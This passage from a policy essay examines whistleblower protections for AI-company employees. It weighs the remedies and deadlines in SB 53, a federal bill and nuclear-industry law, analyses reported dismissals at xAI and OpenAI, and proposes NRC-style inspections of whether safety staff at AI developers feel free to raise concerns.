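| Reinstatement | Yes; can begin after the judge's decision | Possibly, through a temporary injunction | Yes; can begin after the investigation |
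| Back pay | Yes | Not mentioned | Double, with interest |
| Damages | Compensatory | Not mentioned | Compensatory |
| Legal fees | Yes | The judge may award them | Yes |

An employee in California would have to get back pay and damages through other state laws. The employee could claim wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, which can lead to punitive damages, or sue under the general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5. Another section of the Labor Code presumes retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report of lawbreaking, although the employer can rebut this. The presumption may not cover an employee who reported a catastrophic risk that involved no lawbreaking.

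The best feature of SB 53 is the temporary injunction. A judge can grant one if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and the developer can't suspend it by appealing. In principle this could keep a researcher employed until the trial, much like the paid "holding period" that the NRC proposed in 1997 and then dropped. The developer can still discipline the researcher for something unrelated to speaking up, so the two sides may argue about the reason for the dismissal at the first hearing.

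The deadlines can matter in cases like the one reported in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued under California law in June 2026. The suit alleges that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected safety mechanisms for the chatbot Grok and abruptly fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was to present to company leaders on AI safety. xAI and its parent, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

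More than eight months passed between the dismissal and the suit. A complaint to the Labor Department that June would have been too late if Kim had been a nuclear worker, and also under the federal bill if the 90-day limit applies. Kim might have filed sooner under a shorter deadline, but someone who has just lost a job has to find a lawyer and work out whether the law covers them, and AI employees have few earlier cases to go by. Congress should give them at least 180 days to file, and a year would be better.

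### Back pay for people paid in shares

Most of a reactor operator's pay is wages, so it's easy to calculate what the operator lost. At an AI developer, much of an employee's pay may be shares that vest, meaning the employee receives them gradually by staying.

Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $300,000 and has another $1 million in shares vesting each year. The company fires the researcher, who is out of work for six months and then joins a rival for $400,000 a year plus $800,000 in shares. The researcher wins the case two years after the dismissal, by which time the first company's shares have tripled in value. When calculating lost pay, courts normally subtract what the employee earned elsewhere.

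| How the court treats the shares | Lost pay | Pay from new job | Back pay | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $0 | $0 |
| Uses the price at dismissal | $2.6 million | $1.8 million | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |
| Uses the price at judgment | $6.6 million | $1.8 million | $4.8 million | $9.6 million |

The same dismissal could therefore cost the company nothing or almost $10 million. The last row assumes that the rival's shares didn't rise, which makes the claim larger. Section 211 covers compensation as well as back pay, and courts have sometimes awarded lost stock in employment cases, so the first row is probably the least likely. However, none of the three laws sets a date for valuing the shares, so the two sides could dispute how much they were worth.

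Good AI researchers can often find another job quickly, perhaps at higher pay. Because their new earnings are subtracted from back pay, their former employer may owe them little or nothing even if it plainly broke the law, and doubling the back pay would not change that much. This is fair to the researcher, who hasn't lost much money, but it does little to deter the company. That is a good reason to add a fine that doesn't depend on the employee's losses.

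Reinstatement could be worth more than back pay if the company had to treat the researcher as though they had never left. The researcher would then receive the shares that should have vested and could take part in any share sale they had missed. A law could state this requirement explicitly and also address stock options, since departing employees often have only a few months to buy the shares their vested options cover and may not have the cash.

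Restoring the job itself is harder. After two years, the researcher's team may have broken up and the model they worried about may be obsolete. A company that says it no longer trusts the researcher could give them a salary and a desk but keep them away from unreleased models. Section 211 requires the employer to restore the terms, conditions and privileges of the old job, which should include access to the same kind of information. If reinstatement is unworkable, courts can award future pay instead. Some researchers would prefer the money, but their colleagues would not see someone raise a concern, win and return to work.

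### The executive OpenAI dismissed in January

In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team, in early January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. She had also told colleagues that the company's safeguards against child-exploitation content were not effective enough.

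The reason OpenAI gave for firing Beiermeister was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She told the newspaper that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was not related to any issue she had raised.

To win a retaliation case, she would first have to show that the law protected what she said. SB 53 would probably not help, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't fit harm from erotica. The general whistleblower statute might help if she had reasonable cause to believe the product would break the laws against material that sexually exploits children. If she had only argued that adult mode was a bad product, she would have a much weaker claim.

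She would then have to connect her objections to her firing. Her case would be stronger if the executives who wanted adult mode had also started or steered the investigation, and weaker if a separate department had received the colleague's complaint and handled it without them. If she did make the connection, OpenAI would have to produce evidence that it would have fired a vice president over the same complaint even if she had supported adult mode. The obvious evidence to check would be the investigation records and the outcomes of similar complaints against other executives. None of this is public, and the question can't be answered from either side's statement.

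### The three safety researchers

The second dispute is more complicated because the alleged misconduct and the safety work overlap. Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

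An OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a later OpenAI statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the specific violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini.

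The researchers deny that they did anything outside their jobs. Each describes a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | What they say OpenAI told them | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The problem was how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
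| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting; she had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |

Balesni's version of what OpenAI told him appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary written with two fellow campaigners who side with the researchers. The replies come mostly from the letter that Korbak and colleagues sent to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In the letter, they also deny leaking information for a September news article about models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. They mention a rumor about a shared board memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

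Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Disappearing messages could hide a leak from an employer, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. The messages that would show which explanation is right may no longer exist.

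The test would require the researchers to identify a protected report, which may be the hardest part for them. METR and Redwood are private organizations, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists such groups as protected recipients of an employee's concerns. Even if OpenAI admitted that it fired Korbak for the way he talked to METR, it might still not have broken a whistleblower law. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before they were fired, but neither SB 53 nor the bill protects warnings to the general public.

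Warnings to managers could qualify for protection under SB 53. In their letter, the researchers recall being able to raise safety concerns openly at OpenAI, but they don't identify a particular warning that led to their dismissal. To use SB 53, each of them would need to identify one and show that it concerned a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and that the people who decided on the dismissal knew about it.

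The timing fits both accounts. METR published its report on the break-in in late August, and the dismissals followed about a month later. According to Koch, the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which includes a commitment to work with outside evaluators. This sequence might suggest that the company resented what its researchers had helped outsiders learn. But the researchers also had the most contact with outsiders during those weeks, and so the most opportunities to break a rule about sensitive information.

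If the researchers got past the first stage, OpenAI would have to produce the investigation it has only described. A judge would want to know what the written policy said at the time, whether anyone had approved the conversations, and what happened to other employees who used disappearing messages or shared similar material. The researchers say OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation in real time. If they are right, the company would find it harder to show that it enforced a settled rule against everyone. Its case would be much stronger if the policy was clear and the three had concealed what they shared.

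The three cases could also have different outcomes. Wang's case depends on a mailbox and a request to the IT department, and has little to do with METR. OpenAI might have good evidence against one of the researchers and poor evidence against another.

OpenAI may have reasonable grounds for saying so little in public, since a detailed explanation could reveal the information it wants to protect or intrude on the researchers' privacy. A court could address these concerns by reading documents under seal, but public statements and the letter that 20 House Democrats sent Sam Altman on October 29 offer no such protection. Constantin reports that the lawmakers asked what the researchers shared, with whom and why this was grounds for dismissal. They requested answers by November 13, but they can't force the company to respond to a letter.

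The researchers don't appear to have sued. If they were nuclear workers fired on October 1, they would have until March 30, 2027 to complain to the Labor Department. Under a 90-day limit, they would have only until December 30, 2026.

A small procedural rule would make such cases easier to judge. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason orally, not in writing. A law could require a developer to give any dismissed safety employee a written reason within a week, and to preserve the relevant messages and policies. The company then couldn't improve its explanation after learning what the employee could prove. A company with a good reason would lose very little and would have a dated record of that reason.

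### What a second track adds

All of these procedures depend on the person who lost the job to pursue the case. Some people settle. Others find better work and would rather forget about it, or worry that future employers will see them as troublemakers. Researchers with valuable shares in the company may not want to sue it. In each case, whether the company retaliated may never be decided, though former colleagues will have drawn their own conclusions.

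Forlini quotes Wang on what those conclusions will be: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI rejects the premise. But employees who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs can become more cautious even if the company had excellent reasons. A regulator with the NRC's powers wouldn't have to wait for one of the three researchers to sue. It could ask OpenAI to explain in confidence what rule they had broken, and then ask how the company would make sure the remaining safety staff knew what they could still say and to whom. OpenAI could answer the second question well without reinstating the researchers.

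A regulator can also see patterns that no single case reveals. For example, a developer might have 400 safety employees, 40 of whom file a formal concern during the year. If it dismisses 6 of those 40 and 6 of the other 360, the dismissal rates are 15 percent and less than 2 percent. That difference would justify an investigation even if the company had a plausible reason for each dismissal and each employee lost in court. It wouldn't prove retaliation, because people who expect to lose their jobs may file concerns to protect themselves. The regulator would have to check whether the employees filed before or after they had reason to expect dismissal.

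The second track may require companies to defend the same decision twice. The two agencies can also reach opposite results, as they did at Palisades, which leaves everyone unsure what the rule is. A second track may also be weak, since the NRC rarely upholds a retaliation complaint.

The NRC also voluntarily gives up part of the advantage. If a worker and a company settle through its early mediation program, the agency normally doesn't investigate the retaliation claim. The worker gets paid sooner, and companies would probably settle less often if the NRC might fine them anyway. An AI regulator could compromise by letting a settlement end the individual's claim and prevent any fine based on it, while keeping the right to ask how the company treats other people who raise concerns.

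For AI employees, the second track is mostly missing. California's attorney general can't use SB 53's fines to punish retaliation, and the federal bill would give the Labor Department a role only after an individual complains.

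## Inspecting a workplace where people may be afraid to speak

The NRC can examine a plant's workplace before any employee has alleged retaliation, a power with no equivalent in US AI laws. When the NRC cut back its routine inspections in September 2026, it kept the objective of confirming that each company has a safety-conscious work environment. If a routine visit or a series of worrying reports suggests that people are afraid to speak up, the agency can send a team to ask them about it.

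### Why inspectors went to Palisades

The NRC sent such a team in 2026 to Palisades, a single-reactor plant in Michigan. Entergy closed the plant in 2022, and Holtec took it over to dismantle it but later decided to restart it. According to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026), it is set to be the first US reactor to restart after closing for decommissioning.

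The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), a letter to Holtec dated October 13, gives the agency's reasons for the inspection. Routine inspections and "other avenues" had produced signs of possible problems. The letter doesn't name the other avenues, but they probably included employees' reports. People at Palisades sent the NRC 12 allegations in the first nine months of 2026, up from 3 in all of 2024, while no other reactor site had more than 7.

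A growing workforce explains part of the rise in allegations. Holtec has reported almost 600 employees at Palisades, nearly three times as many as in mid-2022, plus about 1,000 contractors. But the NRC received only one allegation in 2022, so allegations seem to have grown faster than the workforce.

People at the plant had also been working long hours. Starting in August 2025, the NRC had repeatedly let Holtec use the looser work-hour limits that normally apply during an outage, to help it finish the restart work. NRC inspectors treat heavy overtime as something that can make people reluctant to raise concerns, although the agency didn't mention overtime in the October letter.

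Palisades had a similar problem under Entergy. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulators flag concerns over safety culture among security officers at Palisades* (2014) reported that the safety culture had improved in some parts of the plant, but that the NRC still had concerns about the security officers. The next year, the NRC rejected one former officer's claim that supervisors had retaliated against her. That decision did not settle whether her colleagues were afraid to speak. Michigan Public's *Regulators find former Palisades employee did not face discrimination after raising concerns* (2015) noted that such complaints were common among the plant's security officers, and that the NRC was separately investigating whether their chilled environment had improved.

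### How the inspectors work

The team at Palisades used Inspection Procedure 93100, which the NRC wrote to follow up on signs of a chilled workplace. The NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021), a draft showing the existing procedure marked up with proposed changes, describes the method in detail.

Inspectors start with records from the previous 18 months, including allegations, employee concerns program files and the company's own surveys. They look for large backlogs, schedule pressure, and supervisors who discourage people from raising concerns.

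The inspectors then talk to the staff in focus groups and individual interviews. A focus group has 8 to 12 people from the same work group and lasts about an hour, with one inspector leading and another taking notes. The inspectors pick the names at random from the organization chart so that managers can't send only satisfied employees. Supervisors meet in separate groups. Individual interviews last about half an hour, and the draft suggests talking to 10 to 20 percent of each work group.

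Inspectors can watch how supervisors and employees interact, for instance in the briefing before a job. They also compare what people tell them with the files. If an employee says a concern was never resolved, the inspectors look for it in the concerns program's records and check what the company did.

For each problem, inspectors try to establish which concerns people hesitate to raise, which channels they hesitate to use, how long this has gone on and whose behavior caused it. Inspectors don't have to prove why a manager fired someone, which many retaliation cases fail to do.

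The NRC uses the answers only in aggregate, to avoid identifying anyone. An employee who wants a reply about a particular hazard can contact the inspectors privately, and the agency then handles the matter as an allegation. An inspection team of about three people usually needs no more than a week on site, and the draft estimates 40 to 80 hours of work.

### Two departments out of a whole plant

The Palisades inspection ran from July 20 to September 3. The three inspectors were the manager of the NRC's safety culture program, a reactor inspector and a senior resident inspector. They reviewed records, observed work and interviewed staff. The NRC did not state in its letter how many people they interviewed. At the recommended rate, they would have needed to interview 60 to 120 Holtec employees to cover every group, not counting contractors.

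The inspectors found no violations and concluded that most people at Palisades felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns. The exceptions were the supply chain and quality assurance departments, where employees hesitated to use all the available channels for fear of retaliation.

These are bad places for people to keep quiet, because a restart depends on buying the right parts and on checking that others have done their work properly. Holtec's managers could also have spotted the trouble themselves. According to the NRC, the company's corrective action records and employee concerns program already contained signs of it, and whatever managers had done about it had not worked.

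Reports can go missing for reasons other than fear. Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026) described two days in February when sensors detected elevated airborne radiation. Staff did not alert the radiation protection manager as required, and did not write reports on several occasions when conditions called for stopping work. They may have been afraid, rushed or badly trained, and an inspector who only counted reports couldn't tell which. The NRC has not connected the episode to the two chilled departments.

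The NRC asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the letter and to have an independent organization with nuclear experience evaluate the work environment. Holtec was to send a plan for the evaluation within 30 days, covering:

- what it would do right away to make sure work was acceptable in the meantime
- how the evaluators would be independent of the departments concerned
- how it would find out whether other departments had the same problem
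- how it would measure whether its corrections worked
- how it would deal with the effectiveness of its corrective action and employee concerns programs

The NRC wanted to meet Holtec about two weeks after receiving the plan, which was due by November 12. No reply from the company appears to be public.

These were requests, but the NRC has been firmer in the past. In 2000 it investigated a complaint from a senior scientist at the University of Missouri's research reactor. It found that staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns, but did not substantiate retaliation. The NRC (2001) then required the university to respond within 60 days, in writing and under oath. The agency had cited the same reactor in 1994 for retaliating against two employees, and the new findings made it doubt that the university's earlier corrections had lasted.

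The restart at Palisades continued. The NRC wrote that it remained confident in the restart because of other protections, such as independent verification of work and supervisors' oversight. The day after the letter, it approved an emergency plan for moving a fuel assembly that had tipped over during loading (Dwyer, 2026, *Regulators approve plan to remove damaged fuel assembly at Palisades*). By November 30, Holtec had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and was preparing to test the reactor's control and safety systems.

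The decision is defensible, since the inspectors found people afraid to speak up in two departments and no violations. But the NRC's reasoning is a little troubling, because quality assurance staff usually do some of the independent checking that the agency was relying on. The decision also weakens any expectation that a regulator will use its power over a company's license whenever it finds a team afraid to raise concerns. The result at Palisades was a public letter and a request for an outside evaluation.

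### A protocol for an AI developer

An AI regulator could adopt most of Procedure 93100. It should inspect every large developer once a year, and sooner if reports rise sharply or several safety researchers leave at once.

Inspectors would have to sample differently at an AI developer, because its most important safety teams can be very small. Suppose 4 of the 12 people who test models for dangerous capabilities are afraid to speak. If inspectors interviewed 20 percent of the team, or about two people, chosen at random, there is a 42 percent chance that neither would be one of the four. Inspectors should therefore interview everyone in a safety team of up to about 15 people, and use the NRC's 10 to 20 percent sample for larger groups. They should include contractors and choose the interviewees themselves from a staff list.

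The NRC's questions need only modest changes.

| What NRC inspectors ask about | A version for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Hostile responses to problem reports | Do you know of anyone who got a hostile response after reporting a bad test result or asking for a delay? |
| Statements or actions that discourage concerns | Has anyone said or done anything that would make you think twice about putting a concern in writing? |
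| Discouraging events in the last 18 months | Has a dismissal or reorganization in the past year made people more careful about what they raise? |
| Reported problems that nobody dealt with | What should the company have fixed before its last release? |
| Heavy overtime | Did your team have time to finish its tests before that release? |
| The concerns program's ability to protect identities | If you used the anonymous channel, would your manager guess it was you? |

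An anonymous survey would reach people whom the inspectors don't interview. Contra Costa Health's *Safety Culture Assessment* (2024), guidance from a California county, recommends that industrial facilities ultimately assess attitudes toward safety in each work group. It includes an example refinery survey with 98 items in 13 categories. Ten statements would be enough for an AI developer, and more people would finish them. The regulator should run the survey and collect the answers itself, since employees may not trust a survey that their employer hosts. It shouldn't give the company exact results for small teams, because a manager who learns that 11 of 12 people feel free to speak may wonder who the twelfth is.

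Inspectors should also read the files on about 20 closed concerns chosen at random, and on every concern from the past year about a decision to release a model. For each, they would check whether the company answered the employee's question. If the employee's name is known, they could then ask that person whether the file is accurate. If people in interviews describe serious concerns that appear in no file, employees are raising them in conversation and the company is losing track of them.

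Procedure 93100 doesn't include a review of departures, but an AI regulator's inspections should. Inspectors should count people who moved from a safety team to another part of the company as well as those who left the company. High turnover alone proves little in an industry where rivals often hire each other's staff, so inspectors should call former team members and ask why they left the team.

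The hardest part is deciding when all this adds up to a finding. The NRC describes a chilled environment as one where a group's willingness to report concerns "is inhibited", with no number attached. An AI regulator could make a finding against a team when two conditions hold:

1. At least a quarter of the team, and no fewer than three people, would hesitate to raise a serious concern through one of the main channels.
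2. Some other kind of evidence agrees, such as the files, a specific event that several people describe, or the accounts of people who left.

The threshold of a quarter is arbitrary, but there is a reason to set it near that level. If a quarter of a team would keep quiet, a hazard that only one member has noticed has about a one in four chance of going unreported.

A first finding should lead to a public letter and a plan from the company within two weeks. The inspectors should return six months later, because the Missouri reactor's corrections apparently didn't last. Delaying a release should remain a last resort.

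### An illustration: one chilled team in a company of 1,000

Suppose a regulator asks all 1,000 people at an AI developer whether they could raise a safety concern without fear of retaliation, and everyone answers.

| Team | People | Answered yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and product | 700 | 658 | 94% |
| Research | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| Security | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Policy and legal | 28 | 25 | 89% |
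| Dangerous-capability testing | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Whole company | 1,000 | 924 | 92% |

The company average is far above the 70 percent that the Future of Life Institute treats as good practice, but it barely reflects the answers of the 12 testers, who are the people most likely to discover that a model can help someone make a weapon. If all 12 had answered yes, the average would have risen by less than one percentage point.

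Interviews with a random tenth of the whole company might not reveal the problem either. A sample of 100 people would have about a 28 percent chance of including no testers. If it included only one, the inspectors might dismiss that person as a single disgruntled employee.

The inspectors interview all 12 team members. Eight say they would now hesitate to put an objection in writing, and most of them describe the same meeting in June, when a director told a tester that written objections "create problems for everyone". Two former members also mention the meeting. The files show that the team raised 11 formal concerns in the first half of the year and 2 in the second half, when it ran more tests. Both conditions are met, so the regulator makes a finding about this team alone.

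If the nine who didn't answer yes had instead said in their interviews that they were angry that managers had released a model against their advice, but were still willing to object next time, that would be a disagreement about safety, perhaps a serious one. The inspectors should then look into the release without calling the team chilled.

### Who could do the inspecting

The government evaluators that the draft SAFE AI Act would place inside AI companies are the closest match to the NRC's resident inspectors. People who work in the building every day notice when a team stops speaking up in meetings. But the evaluators' job under the draft would be to test models, and a developer could fairly object if they began asking about managers. They would also depend on the company's testers for help, which might make them reluctant to report that those testers were afraid of their boss. The evaluators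 should probably pass on what they notice and leave the interviews to a separate team.

Independent verification organizations have a somewhat better claim to this role, because the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have them assess a developer's governance. That could easily include whether bad news reaches the people who decide on a release. But access to the company's records doesn't guarantee them private interviews with employees who are afraid to speak.

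The auditors planned under the White House accord could start soonest. The accord's forthcoming standards for internal controls will largely determine whether they examine the workplace. Those standards could call for private interviews but couldn't compel a company to allow them.

Assessing workplace culture is therefore not clearly part of anyone's job. Any of the bills could fix this by adding one sentence that requires the evaluator or auditor to assess whether staff and contractors can raise safety concerns, and gives it the right to interview them in private.

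Private auditors and government staff could also share the work. The NRC asked Holtec to hire the evaluator at Palisades but wanted to discuss the plan first. It has a procedure for checking a company's assessment of its own culture and deciding whether the company's corrections are sufficient. An AI regulator could do the same and repeat a few of the auditor's interviews each year. An auditor who depends on the developer's fees would then have a reason to be honest.

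If government did everything itself, the inspections would take only about two people's casework time for a year. This estimate assumes, like the earlier one for a reporting office, that developers have 20,000 people working on frontier AI. Interviewing 10 percent of them for half an hour each, with two inspectors present, would take 2,000 inspector-hours. Reading files at six developers might take another 900.

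### Can inspectors judge fear fairly?

The NRC has continued to assess workplaces, although its commissioners worried in 2003 that the results would be subjective. The NRC (2019) reasons that a company's values show up in its policies and programs, which inspectors can evaluate. For a full safety culture assessment, the NRC assigns two assessors to observe selected work in each area, so the result doesn't depend on one person's impression.

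This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. A 2023 review by NRC staff recommended better safety culture training for inspectors. It also recommended expanding Procedure 93100 to cover more than the fear of speaking up, which the NRC said would let inspectors prompt companies to act before a plant's performance rating had fallen far. An AI regulator would begin with less experience than the NRC has now. It could test its reliability by occasionally sending two teams to the same developer and comparing their conclusions before the teams talk to each other. If the teams often disagreed, the regulator should not base fines on their findings.

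Companies may also coach their staff. An employee who has just had training on speaking up knows the right answer. The NRC's questions are fairly resistant to coaching because many of them are about events. Inventing a consistent account of how the company handled the last three concerns is harder than saying "I feel free to raise concerns." NRC inspectors explain the term "safety-conscious work environment" to interviewees who don't know it, so nobody gains much by memorizing the definition. Former employees are also harder to coach. Inspectors still can't rule coaching out, so a clean result should count for less than a bad one.

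### Remote staff and short release cycles

Focus groups suit a plant where everyone works on site. Many AI employees work from home or in other cities, and a company laptop may record a video interview. Inspectors could call employees on their personal phones, outside working hours if they prefer. The NRC's draft already suggests small groups and late interviews for plant staff who work shifts and are hard to gather in one room.

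AI teams also merge, split and change managers often, so a finding about a team may soon be out of date. Inspectors should track the people on a team instead of the team itself. If a chilled team of 12 is split among three new teams, inspectors should return to interview the same 12 people and whoever now works for their former manager.

Speed is a bigger difficulty. At Palisades, 85 days passed between the start of the inspection and the letter, and a developer could release a new model in that time. Within two weeks of the last interview, an AI regulator should tell the company what it has found, even if the written report takes longer. If someone mentions a specific danger during an interview, inspectors should report it the same day to the office that receives safety concerns.

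### Managers' decisions and employees' dissent

AI executives would probably complain, as the nuclear industry did, that inspectors were intruding into management. A company has to be able to overrule its safety team, move people between projects and dismiss those who do poor work. Inspectors should therefore ask whether people could object before a decision and whether anyone explained the outcome, rather than judge whether the decision was right. A manager who reads an employee's report, disagrees with it and tells the employee why has done what the NRC expects.

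Employees have reasons to worry about inspections too. Some people at AI developers think their company should slow down or stop, and some openly oppose the government's AI policy. They may not want to discuss their workplace with federal officials, especially since several of the companies have close relations with the White House. A badly designed inspection could give officials a list of dissenters, or prompt a company to look for them.

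Interviews should be voluntary, and inspectors should not ask for anyone's views on AI policy. The law should allow officials to use interview notes only to inspect the workplace or follow up a safety concern, and should require them to destroy the names after the return visit. Inspectors should not count strong dissent against the company. If a researcher regularly tells colleagues that the next model is too dangerous to build and still gets fair reviews and interesting work, others on the team have some reason to think they can speak up too.
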